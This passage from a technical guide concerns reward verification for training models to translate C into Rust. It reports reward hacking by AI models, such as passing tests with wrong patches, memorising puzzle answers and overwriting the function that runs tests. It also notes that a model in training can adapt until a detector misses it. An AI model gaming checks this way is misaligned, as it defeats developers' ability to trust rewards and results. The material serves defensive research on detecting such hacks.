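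An agent that tries to cheat can find gaps that ordinary attempts haven't reached. In Rajan's audit, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests with a patch that behaved differently from the reference on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. The rate depends on the attacker as much as on the tests, so the developer should use an attacker at least as capable as the model in training. The developer should also compare each supposed cheat with the reference, because when Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see any of the correct fix, 31% of its passing "cheats" were the correct fix.

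Finally, the developer should keep one check out of training and run it regularly on the same attempts as the reward. The two pass rates may differ from the start because one check is stricter, so growth in the gap is more informative than its size. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* uses a second check in this way on logic puzzles. Models passed the ordinary checker by listing the answer for each example, and a check on equivalent versions of the puzzle revealed that their answers contained no general rule. For a translation, the held-back check could be a fuzzer with a separately written input generator. The check is no longer independent if the developer uses its results to pick the best version of the model.

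### Detecting hacks and responding to them

A language model can also look for hacks by reading a record of what an agent did. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests this on 517 records of coding agents at work, 268 of which contain a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the records and three engineers reviewed them. The paper scores detectors by macro F1, which counts both missed hacks and false alarms. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one record at a time and 63% when it compared ten. Detectors had the most trouble with hacks that they could recognise only by understanding the purpose of the code.

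Comparing attempts suits GRPO because GRPO already groups attempts at the same task. But comparison worked better when most of the records were honest. If all eight translations in a group are wrappers around the C program, none of them stands out. Newer models may score higher at detection, but the records are synthetic, and a model in training can change its behaviour until the detector misses it.

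Another experiment compared two ways to handle attempts flagged as cheating. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in an environment where its code could overwrite the function that ran the tests. Without a countermeasure, the trained model cheated on about 79% of test problems. The researchers then either subtracted a penalty from the reward for each flagged attempt or excluded flagged attempts from the training update. With a perfect detector, both methods kept cheating below 1% and the model still learned to program. With artificially weakened detectors, penalties prevented more cheating than exclusion but also harmed learning more, because they punished honest attempts flagged by mistake.

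A penalty can also be too small. In these runs, a correct solution earned 3.5, including 0.5 for its format, and the penalty was 3. If a detector catches 90% of hacks, the average reward for a hack is:

```
0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8
```

An honest failure receives a reward of 0.5. When most attempts at a task fail, hacking still brings more reward on average than failing honestly, and GRPO reinforces it. The penalty would have to exceed 3.33 to remove the incentive.

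The researchers also tried training with prompts that asked the model to cheat and removing the request afterwards, hoping the model would cheat only when asked. This gave modest and unreliable protection. In runs where cheating spread despite a learned detector, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. Each setting had only three runs, and their results varied a good deal.

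In code translation, the grading environment can block many shortcuts directly, so a model-based detector is more useful for choosing which rewarded attempts people should read.

### A plan for one C-to-Rust run

All the costs and error rates in this example are invented. A model makes 1,000 attempts at translating C functions, and 200 are right. Each stage checks only the attempts that passed the one before, and an attempt that fails any stage gets a reward of 0.

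| Stage | Processor time per attempt | Right attempts left | Wrong attempts left | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | – | 200 | 800 | 80% |
| Gates | 10 seconds | 198 | 400 | 67% |
| Hidden tests | 20 seconds | 194 | 80 | 29% |
| Fuzzing against the C | 300 seconds | 192 | 16 | 8% |
| Solver, on a quarter of tasks | 600 seconds | 189 | 13 | 6% |

The gates compile the program in a clean container without the C source and reject forbidden packages and unapproved unsafe code. Hidden tests then reject most attempts with ordinary mistakes. The fuzzer runs every remaining attempt in a group on the same inputs. The solver checks a function only if it has already proved a known correct translation of it.

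The whole sequence takes about 38 processor-hours, while running every applicable check on every attempt would take 133. The tests use about 37 seconds for each wrong attempt they remove, the fuzzer about 21 minutes, and the solver nearly three hours. With these figures, the solver would be more useful on a sample of attempts or on the most important functions than as a routine part of the reward.

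The table assumes that the fuzzer catches 80% of the wrong programs that passed the hidden tests. Its success rate on all wrong programs would be misleading here, because a fuzzer often misses the same mistakes that the tests miss. If it catches only half of the wrong programs that passed the tests, 17% of the attempts left after fuzzing are wrong instead of 8%. The developer should therefore measure each stage on the attempts that reach it.

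The same checks are too weak for much harder tasks. If only 20 of the 1,000 attempts are right and the error rates stay the same, about half of the attempts that pass the fuzzer are wrong. The developer can leave those tasks until the model has improved on easier ones, or run the fuzzer for much longer on the few attempts that pass.

Before training starts, the developer collects 300 attempts that pass every stage, fuzzes them overnight and has people read each disagreement, along with 50 programs that showed none. The causes of the errors matter more than their number. Twelve wrong programs with twelve unrelated mistakes are acceptable at the start, because scattered errors did little harm in the experiments by Zhang and by Plesner and colleagues. If nine of the twelve mishandle text that isn't valid UTF-8, the tests need to include such text before training begins, because the model could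 learn that mistake and repeat it on every task. Repeating the audit every 100 steps would show whether the share of wrong programs or the gap to the held-back check is growing. If either grows, training should stop until the developer has found the cause.

No experiment has established what percentage of wrong rewards is safe for translation. A sensible rule is to fix any false accept that an agent could repeat across many tasks through a single habit, even if it is rare at first, and to tolerate a few percent of unrelated ones.

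### The weakest check worth training on

The judgements in the table below are based on how each check works and what it tends to miss. They assume the gates are already in place.

| Code | Weakest check worth training on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pure functions | Comparison with the source on random and boundary values | The source gives exact answers cheaply, and boundary values catch many faults that random inputs miss |
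| Parsers | Coverage-guided fuzzing of both programs, starting from real files | Many faults appear only on malformed input, which hand-written tests often leave out |
| Numerical code | Comparison of final and intermediate values, with a separate tolerance for each | A loose tolerance rewards approximate answers, and a final value can hide errors that cancel out |
| Stateful services | Replay of recorded request sequences, comparing responses, stored data and outgoing calls | A service can return the right response and still save the wrong data |
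| Concurrent code | Comparison under many controlled thread orders, with a race detector | An ordinary run tries only one order, and a fault may need a rare one |
| Cryptography | Proof of equivalence or of a full specification, with a separate timing check | A fault may affect one input in 2⁶⁴, and correct outputs can still leak a secret through timing |

For pure functions, a solver can replace the comparison wherever it finishes quickly. For concurrent code, even the check in the table can miss a faulty lock, so it is safer to have people design the locking and the model translate the code around it. Most developers won't have a proof tool fast enough to check every attempt at a cryptographic routine, so they can train the model only on other code and require a proof for each cryptographic translation before they ship it.
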